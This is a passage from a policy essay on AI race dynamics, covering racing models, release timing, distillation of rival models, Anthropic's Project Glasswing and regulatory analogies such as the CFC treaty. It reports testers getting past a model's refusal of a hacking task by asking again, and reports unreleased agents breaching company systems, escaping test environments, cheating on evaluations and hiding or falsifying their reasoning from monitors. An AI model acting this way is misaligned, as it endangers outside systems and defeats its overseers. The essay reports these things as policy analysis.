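Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would earn more by pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race as well. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe from then on. If it never does, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would have by racing from the start. In this range, whether the objection is true depends on what the firms expect of each other, as when two governments each build a weapon because they are sure the other will.

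Below 0.5, a firm gains by racing even if its rival is willing to pace. But the only harm in the model is the firms' own lost profits, so a hazard too small to make two firms slow down may be much larger than the public would accept. An outside authority therefore has the strongest reason to impose a rule when the firms have no reason to agree on one.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less speed by staying at the threshold. If *g* rose to 0.8, the dividing lines would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45 allows only racing at the lower *g*, but with *g* at 0.8, pacing would be an equilibrium and racing would not.

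### Progress that rivals cannot see

A company's rivals may not know how capable its best model is until the company releases it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before anyone outside a firm sees what it has built. During the delay, a firm that is supposed to be pacing can race in secret and build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay's length. The rival speeds up when it notices, but by then it can't close the gap.

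Pacing fails however short the delay is if the hazard is below the lower dividing line, and it can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the two lines, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the profit figures used above and a constant hazard, the paper's formula implies that firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Secrecy therefore damages cooperation most when the risk is only just large enough for the firms to want to cooperate.

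Secret racing is another reason to check internal use as well as release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research could shorten the delay. The problem may be harder with AI than with the hydrogen bomb, whose tests other countries could detect from far away. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing measures of what it can do are imprecise.

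This is consistent with the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong's race, a team that learns its rival is close can use that knowledge only to cut its precautions. When the race goes on over time, a firm can also use it to check that its rival is keeping to an agreement.

The delay model assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. If a laboratory uses an unreleased system to speed up its research, cheating would be more rewarding than the delay model implies, and some of the danger would come before release.

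### A calibration with three laboratories

Unlike the models described so far, the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) includes a calendar. Three laboratories go through a takeoff period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three.

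Gan takes two of the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing laboratories need 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 75 per cent. He also assumes that they spend half their computing power on capability research. He then models how these laboratories would behave under a common rule that served their joint interest. Gan offers the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

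| Who holds back | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% |
| One laboratory | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
| All three, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 5.8% |

Under the common rule with no limit on the delay, the laboratories would spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on capability research. The delay gives safety research time to catch up, and because computing power keeps growing, even that share is eventually enough to finish the race.

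Gan explains the gap by how much one more month of delay must reduce risk for a laboratory to find it worthwhile. He adds up the monthly risk into a cumulative hazard *H*, so that the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*) and an *H* of 1.39 corresponds to 75 per cent. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces *H* by 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.0075. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize, which adds another 0.075 to the reduction it needs. The total is about 0.083, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

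If one laboratory alone cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, about 27 per cent of the reduction achieved by the common rule with no limit on the delay. Most of this fall comes from the restrained laboratory creating less danger itself. A calculation from Gan's figures shows that the risk would still fall to about 61 per cent if the others did not slow down at all. This depends on his assumption that each laboratory adds a third of the danger. In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a laboratory that drops out removes no danger of its own.

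Even with these favourable assumptions, a laboratory would have to give up most of its commercial prospects to get a quarter of the benefit. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not last, because each signatory would gain by speeding up again.

A rule that requires more safety work but does not limit speed also loses part of its effect, which is Gan's reservation about the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. When every laboratory has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent, because the laboratories race faster in response. If they also kept to the common pace, the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

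An unexpected result of the model is that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real publications are late and incomplete. They would also reach foreign rivals, which the paper does not consider.

That omission limits what we can learn from the calibration about a race between countries. The common rule binds three laboratories in one country and lengthens the work by more than four years. If a foreign laboratory continued at full speed, the whole country would be in the position of the one laboratory that held back. The model also leaves out what customers gain from better AI, and it assumes that the danger ends once the takeoff is complete. The finding that the common rule reduces risk is more robust than the size of the reduction. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent risk instead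 of 75 per cent, the rule still reduces it to 3.8 per cent. But if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, the model no longer accounts for the racing he assumes.

### Players in an online race

These models don't show whether people behave like the firms in them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to play a race online in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose to develop their technology safely, which moved them one step forward, or unsafely, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in every round. Two safe players got 1 unit each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If one player chose safe development and the other unsafe, the safe player got 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4.

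The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and if the two tied, each got 50. A winner who had played unsafe could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

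Over nine rounds, the expected length of the race, two players who always chose the safe option would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose the unsafe option could each expect about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Excluding the first round, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, and still chose it 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two.

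Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and the risks they took in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. The findings about rivalry come from exploring the data afterwards. The clearest is that players tended to copy each other. In one of the simpler analyses, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent had made one.

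The claim in the paper's title, that people take risks when they are losing, is plausible, but the experiment's evidence for it is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead was no longer associated with more caution.

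The danger in the game was also unusual because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, as in the model from *To regulate or not* (2019), on which the game builds. The experiment is therefore some evidence that racing spreads by imitation, but it doesn't show what people do when a rival's accident would ruin them too. Playing for a few pounds is also a poor substitute for the pressures on the head of a company or a government.

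### Who agrees about the risk, and who suffers from it

In most of these models the rivals know how large the risk is and agree about it, but real companies do not. In the example with dividing lines at 0.5 and 1, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 will race whatever its rival does, even if the rival believes it is 0.9 and would gladly slow down. One confident sceptic is therefore enough to prevent a voluntary slowdown. The others would need a rule that binds the sceptic, or evidence that changes its mind. Tests by an authority they all trusted could supply some of that evidence.

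The models also leave out some harms of racing and some of waiting. Rendall and colleagues stress the danger of war. A state that feared a rival's AI was about to make its nuclear weapons useless might be quick to use them in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. A model that includes only the prize for winning and the risk of an accident therefore understates the danger of racing. Waiting could also mean the deaths of patients who would have lived if AI had found a cure sooner, and none of the payoffs include these deaths.

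The most important assumption is that a disaster harms everyone equally. In the earlier example of two teams with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a disaster might instead ruin only the team that causes it and leave the other with half the value of winning. The rival would then give up the chance of benefiting from the leader's failure if it overtook. The leader could raise its safety to about 0.47 before the rival found it worthwhile to overtake, and the risk of disaster would fall from 80 to 53 per cent.

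Many of the harms that a release test would catch are closer to this second case. If a model gives bad medical advice or leaks its users' data, most of the victims are its own customers. A country that prevents such harm benefits even if its rival skips the test, so the race gives it little reason to skip its own. But an engineered pathogen or an AI that nobody controls would not stay in the country that released it. Against those dangers, one-sided rules really are weak, and a country has much more to gain from binding its rivals as well.

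## What public release does to a country's lead

In most formal models of a race, a developer wins by finishing the AI, whether or not it then sells the system. Real developers also benefit considerably from models they have not released. In August 2026 Anthropic described a system called Model 2, which its staff used "heavily" for coding and generating data, and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By May, Anthropic's model Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports.

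A country racing for faster research or military strength can get much of what it wants from AI that only its developers and government use, but one racing for customers or influence abroad has to release something. That release will also help its rivals, to a degree that depends on what the developer makes public.

### What rivals can learn

Publishing a method lets rivals use it. Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and Arbel and Tokson recall that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A rival still needs chips, data and engineers, so it may take years to turn a paper into a competing product. A leading country can also learn from its rivals' releases. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

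When a model's weights are downloadable, the rival can get the finished product on the day of release. The rival needs only machines to run the model, and can retrain it for its own purposes, as DeepSeek did when it built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models. Criminals can download the model too, and its built-in safeguards may not slow them down much. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

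A rival can also benefit just from learning that something works, as DeepSeek did when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. Arbel and Tokson think the release narrowed the gap and also shifted attention from chips and capital, on which the American lead had largely rested, to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate for themselves. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviets learnt in a similar way from the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952.

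A developer can reveal that a technology is possible without releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Every competitor then knew that such a model was possible, though none of them could use it.

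### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company that distils a competitor's model gets millions of worked examples that would otherwise have taken a lot of money and experimentation to produce. It does not get the weights, and it still needs chips and a decent model of its own to start from.

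In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly aimed at programming and software tool use. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were more inventive. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which is the kind of data a developer needs to train a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that DeepSeek could train its own model on the grades.

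Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day. This figure appears in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, an American think tank that wants the United States to lead in technology.

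In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They said Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, according to the unofficial site mythos.one, and Moonshot announced K3 37 days later, on 16 July. In the results Moonshot published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Thirty-seven days is too little time to train so large a model from scratch, so Moonshot presumably used the copied answers in the final stages of training.

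Most of these accusations come from people with an interest in them. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports, and argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that OpenAI disclosed no evidence when it claimed that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-4o. The agencies' advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though neither came out before August 2025. Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which is some evidence of distillation, but V3 could have picked that up from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web.

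It still seems likely that the copying happened on a large scale, since Anthropic traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It is far less certain how much the copying improved the Chinese models. SCSP itself warns that benchmark scores cannot show which gains came from distillation and which Chinese engineers made on their own.

### How long a lead lasts after release

One way to measure a lead is by how old the best closed models were when a downloadable one matched them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this with a broad set of benchmarks, and AISI used hacking tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

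| Downloadable model | What the testers measured | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | General capabilities | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Frontier scores | 93 days | Raschka |
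| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | Frontier scores | 177 days | Raschka |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models have been catching up, at least on hacking. But all these comparisons are with models that companies had already released. The best unreleased models are further ahead, and outsiders do not know by how much.

Suppose a rival working alone would match our new model *u* months after we finish it. If we hold the model back for *h* months and then release it, the rival can learn from the release and catches up *c* months later. Our lead on that model is the smaller of *u* and *h* + *c*.

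Suppose a rival needs nine months to build the model by itself (*u*) and four months to copy it after release (*c*). Releasing the model at once gives the country a lead of four months. If an authority takes three months to approve it, the lead grows to seven. Waiting longer than five months adds nothing, because the rival will have its own model after nine months anyway. If the developer publishes the weights, *c* is close to zero and the lead ends on the day of release.

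A check before release can therefore lengthen a country's lead, as long as its developers keep working while they wait. Anyone who favors racing because the lead matters should welcome some delay between finishing a model and selling it, and has a strong reason to oppose publishing a frontier model's weights.

The gain disappears if another American company releases an equally good model in the meantime, since the rival can copy that one instead. The gain also depends on *u* being larger than *c*. If Chinese companies would have caught up within four months anyway, the release does not shorten the lead.

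*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of an American crackdown on distillation. This suggests that public release can reduce a country's lead, but the forecast does not show how much distillation contributed, because Ahmed also blames export controls and the state of China's own chips. Companies may not be able to stop distillation completely. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) says that direct attacks may be simple enough to block, but developers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model.

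### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried releasing a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to defenders first. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Under the plan in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to fix as many flaws as they could before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

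Within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. It and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them.

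Repairing the flaws took much longer than finding them. By late May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. Programmers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. More access to the model would have helped them little unless it also helped them write and check the repairs.

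Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either. A week later it released Fable 5, which passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, and kept Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, for trusted partners. Defenders had by then had a head start of nine weeks. Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were now good enough, though the US government later ordered it to suspend access to both models for a time.

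Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of unauthorized people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its plan for a limited release. They gained access to the model while it ran under Anthropic's control, but did not get a copy of it. The security agencies' lists of models that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled include Fable 5 but no version of Mythos. This may mean that the limited release prevented the two companies from distilling Mythos, or only that the agencies did not detect it.

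In September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### The case for releasing widely

Developers use the income from one model to build the next. When OpenAI announced its plan for Astra, it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast. If lost income slows the next model by more than the wait adds to the lead, waiting harms the country's position. A limited release brings in some money, although Glasswing excluded most potential customers. Once the free credits ran out, its participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million that it generated.

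Developers also learn from their customers. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the gap with American models, attributes part of the American advantage to feedback from real work and data from users worldwide. It predicts that Chinese companies will need another one or two years to match American models at long, complicated programming tasks. This is one commentator's judgement, but if it is right, a long delay before release would weaken one source of the American lead. A few hundred partners can supply some of that feedback and data, but with much less variety.

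Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced defensive tools, so releasing a model only to a chosen group of 200 leaves out nearly all of these defenders. It also gives the group's members an advantage over their competitors. In June investors and executives objected to ad hoc decisions about who could use which model, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Published standards for approval would answer that objection better than abolishing the checks.

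The argument about worldwide influence mostly concerns open models. According to Huxiu, Chinese models made up about 41 per cent of the past year's downloads of open models from Hugging Face, the main online library for them. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that its developer will change or withdraw it. Chinese open models are also cheap. In AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

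*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, warns that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Washington worries about the spread of Chinese models partly because CAISI has found security weaknesses and censorship in DeepSeek's. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026).

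These are good reasons to publish some American models, but those models do not have to be the strongest. An American open model about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would give China little that it lacks and add little to what criminals can already download. The objection that someone else will build it is most convincing here, because someone else has already released a comparable model. Since Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, American companies could publish a model considerably better than Ergo without giving away their lead.

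People seem willing to use American open models. CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after its release, had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. By those figures, gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads as R1 in the first month after release.

Matching what rivals have published is risky because each side may then feel it must publish something slightly better. Wanting to match rivals is also no reason to publish a model that is ahead of every open one. Publishing such a model would end the country's lead and the months it gives defenders to prepare.

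### What a rule on release misses

Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. During tests, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) breached the company's internal systems and hacked into Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta reported that models had escaped from their own closed test environments. Fortune (2026) adds that models being tested internally at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world. A test required only before release would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

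In November more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. One reason was that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, including by getting round safety measures. Another was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

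The people who are most worried may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter, so it is hard to tell how common these views are. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

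Anthropic is right about the danger from the model itself. Holding back release is a poor defence against a model that its own developer cannot control, because a model that deceives the people monitoring it can do so just as well inside the company. Keeping the model internal does stop strangers from misusing it, and makes the model much harder for rivals to distil.

A strict rule that covers only release could make that second danger worse. If a company has to pass a demanding test to sell a model but none to use it internally, it has a reason to keep more of its models for its own use. Mills reports that some people see keeping frontier models inside the companies as a solution, with outsiders offered products for science, mathematics and business instead. That could bring in money while giving rivals less to copy, but fewer outsiders would be able to examine the models and find their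 faults.

A rule on release also doesn't prevent theft. A rival that steals the weights gets everything that publication would have given it, possibly before the country's own defenders have the model. In the calculation above, theft reduces *u* to almost nothing, so holding the model back no longer protects the lead. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models are stored in private companies' networked data centres, which are easier to break into than the government sites that hold nuclear secrets. They know of at least one case of intruders stealing proprietary data from a major AI company, and others may have gone unnoticed. The forum users who got into Mythos Preview on its first day had far fewer resources than a foreign intelligence service.

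## How national rules can come to bind rivals

A safety rule that starts in one country can spread to others. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. By 2009 every member state of the United Nations had joined a treaty to phase out CFCs.

### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974, chemists proposed that CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory two years later, and three American agencies then decided to ban CFCs as propellants, the gases that push a spray out of its can. Sprays were the easiest use to give up because cheap substitutes existed. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the aerosol industry might lose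 $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists exemptions for inhalers, aircraft maintenance and some insecticides.

Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans, but the European Community cut the use of CFCs in sprays by only about 30 per cent. Meanwhile, the use of CFCs in refrigerators, foam and solvents kept growing. By 1986 world production of the two main CFCs was back to roughly its 1974 level. The American ban had gained some time, but it could not protect the ozone layer on its own.

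When the EPA proposed in 1980 to limit total CFC production, American companies complained that they would lose business to foreign competitors who faced no such limit. DuPont, the largest producer, started a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. It also suspended research on alternatives once Ronald Reagan took office, according to *Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy*, an article on SourceWatch, a wiki run by critics of corporate lobbying. The EPA did not go ahead with the limit, and the industry avoided one for several years.

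In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would accept a limit on the growth of production, provided the limit applied worldwide. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before. An environmental group had also sued the EPA, which now had a deadline for deciding on new rules. American producers could therefore expect limits at home whatever happened abroad, and a treaty would at least put their competitors under the same limits. *The CFC Ban and DuPont's Regulatory Strategy* (1997) traces DuPont's flexibility partly to Irving Shapiro, its chairman in the 1970s, who thought the industry's usual public resistance to environmental laws was counterproductive.

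A national rule, or a serious threat of one, can turn companies that opposed regulation into supporters of a common rule. They still complain about foreign competitors, but now they ask their government to bind those competitors too.

### Making it costly to stay out

The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), they agreed to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996 for rich countries and by 2010 for poorer ones.

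When a treaty makes its members produce less of a product, factories in other countries can make more and sell it to them, so staying out becomes more profitable as more countries join. Economists call this leakage, and it can make the treaty less effective. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains how the Montreal Protocol prevented it. Members had to limit their consumption of CFCs as well as their production, and the treaty banned them from trading CFCs, or products containing CFCs, with non-members. A country that stayed out therefore could not sell refrigerators containing CFCs to members.

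Suppose staying out saves a country 6, and every tenth of the world market that joins the treaty costs an outsider 1 in lost trade. If members make up half the market, the outsider loses 5 and should stay out. If they make up 70 per cent, it loses 7 and should join, which shrinks the market left to the remaining outsiders. The negotiators made sure the treaty would start with a large bloc by requiring countries responsible for two-thirds of world CFC consumption to ratify it before it could take effect.

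Barrett reports that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because imposing the ban would have helped the countries that did it, by preventing leakage. Threats of harsh punishment are often not believable, because the punishment would hurt the punisher too.

The treaty also offered poorer countries looser limits at first and, from 1990, a fund to cover the cost of complying. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Because the trade ban and the fund operated at the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

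Promises to do more if others do the same have a poorer record. In 1992 the European Community offered to introduce a carbon tax if other rich countries did too, and at the Kyoto climate talks in 1997 it offered a 15 per cent cut in emissions on similar terms. Barrett notes that the others rejected both offers. Others can refuse a conditional promise without penalty. Anthropic's commitments that apply only if other developers adopt them too have the same weakness, unless a government or customers give those developers a reason to agree.

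Barrett also warns that conditions for the ozone treaty were unusually favourable. Ozone depletion harms every country, the deaths from skin cancer would have cost far more than the substitutes did, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell replacements. CFCs also offered no military advantage. AI meets these conditions much less well. Governments disagree about how large the danger is, and a country that gives up a powerful model may have no safe substitute that does the same work.

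Trade bans do not always persuade countries to join a treaty. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points out that the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members. But the United States has never ratified the waste treaty, and it still trades waste with members under separate agreements that the treaty allows. Exceptions like these make it easier for countries to stay out.

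### Selling to a strict market

A government can bind foreign companies that want to sell to its citizens without a treaty, as the FDA does with Chinese drug makers. An American approval rule for AI services would likewise apply to Chinese services offered in the United States. The rule would then put American developers at a disadvantage only if it slowed development, or in other countries, where their rivals would not have to wait for approval.

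Companies sometimes go further and follow the strictest rule everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the European Union's influence on products worldwide. When the EU required phones to use a common charging socket, Apple changed the socket on iPhones everywhere. The effect depends on a market that companies do not want to give up, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and a product that is expensive to make in several versions.

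Software often does not meet the last condition. The EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, and Microsoft extended its main rights to customers around the world. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer came under the European law. In 2024 Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU, as a new law required, but kept its old rules in the United States.

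AI developers have also released products in Europe late or not at all. In 2023, Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU two months after releasing it in 180 other countries and territories. Meta held back some models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that European law did not apply to the company. The regulator ordered DeepSeek's service blocked, but Italians could still download its models' weights.

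How far a rule spreads may depend on which part of the system it covers. A developer can easily filter a chatbot's answers differently in each country. But training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will usually train one for the whole world. This makes it harder to follow a rule about how to train the model, or what the model must be unable to do, in only one market.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, offers some evidence for both sides. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that shows how to meet the act's duties for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. But Europeans worry about falling behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU has since moved them from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules will apply to AI built into products such as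 medical devices from August 2028. The Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive and pointed out that the technical standards were not ready.

This delay left the duties for general-purpose models in place, so it is weak evidence of whether the EU would give up on regulating frontier AI. But it shows that the fear of losing a race can weaken a rule before it has had time to spread. A company deciding whether to build its worldwide product around European law now has a reason to wait.

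Even a firm rule of this kind affects only what companies want to sell, so it does not cover a foreign army's AI or a model a foreign laboratory uses only internally.

### China's checks before launch

*Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter from Navigating AI Risks, gives several examples of China restricting technology companies. The government's crackdown on these companies in 2021 cut their market value by about $1 trillion. A 2022 regulation made companies submit security assessments of the algorithms that recommend content to users. These examples contradict Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whom the newsletter quotes as saying in an interview that China "is not busy stopping things because of regulation".

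Since August 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment before they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company tests the model, then sends the results and details of its training data to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the model with their own questions, and the national office makes the final decision. Chinese law calls this step a filing, but it is much closer to approval than to notification, because a company may not launch until the regulator has registered the service. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

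A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for. They include content that undermines the state or socialist values, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The standard sets these minimum tests:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
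| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A company cannot pass the last test with a model that refuses everything. The test covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so the model cannot avoid politics.

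These tests are strict on censorship but poorly suited to catastrophic risks. A model that gave dangerous help with one question in 200 would easily pass a test with a 90 per cent pass mark, and none of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A government framework published in September 2025 discusses those dangers, but it is voluntary.

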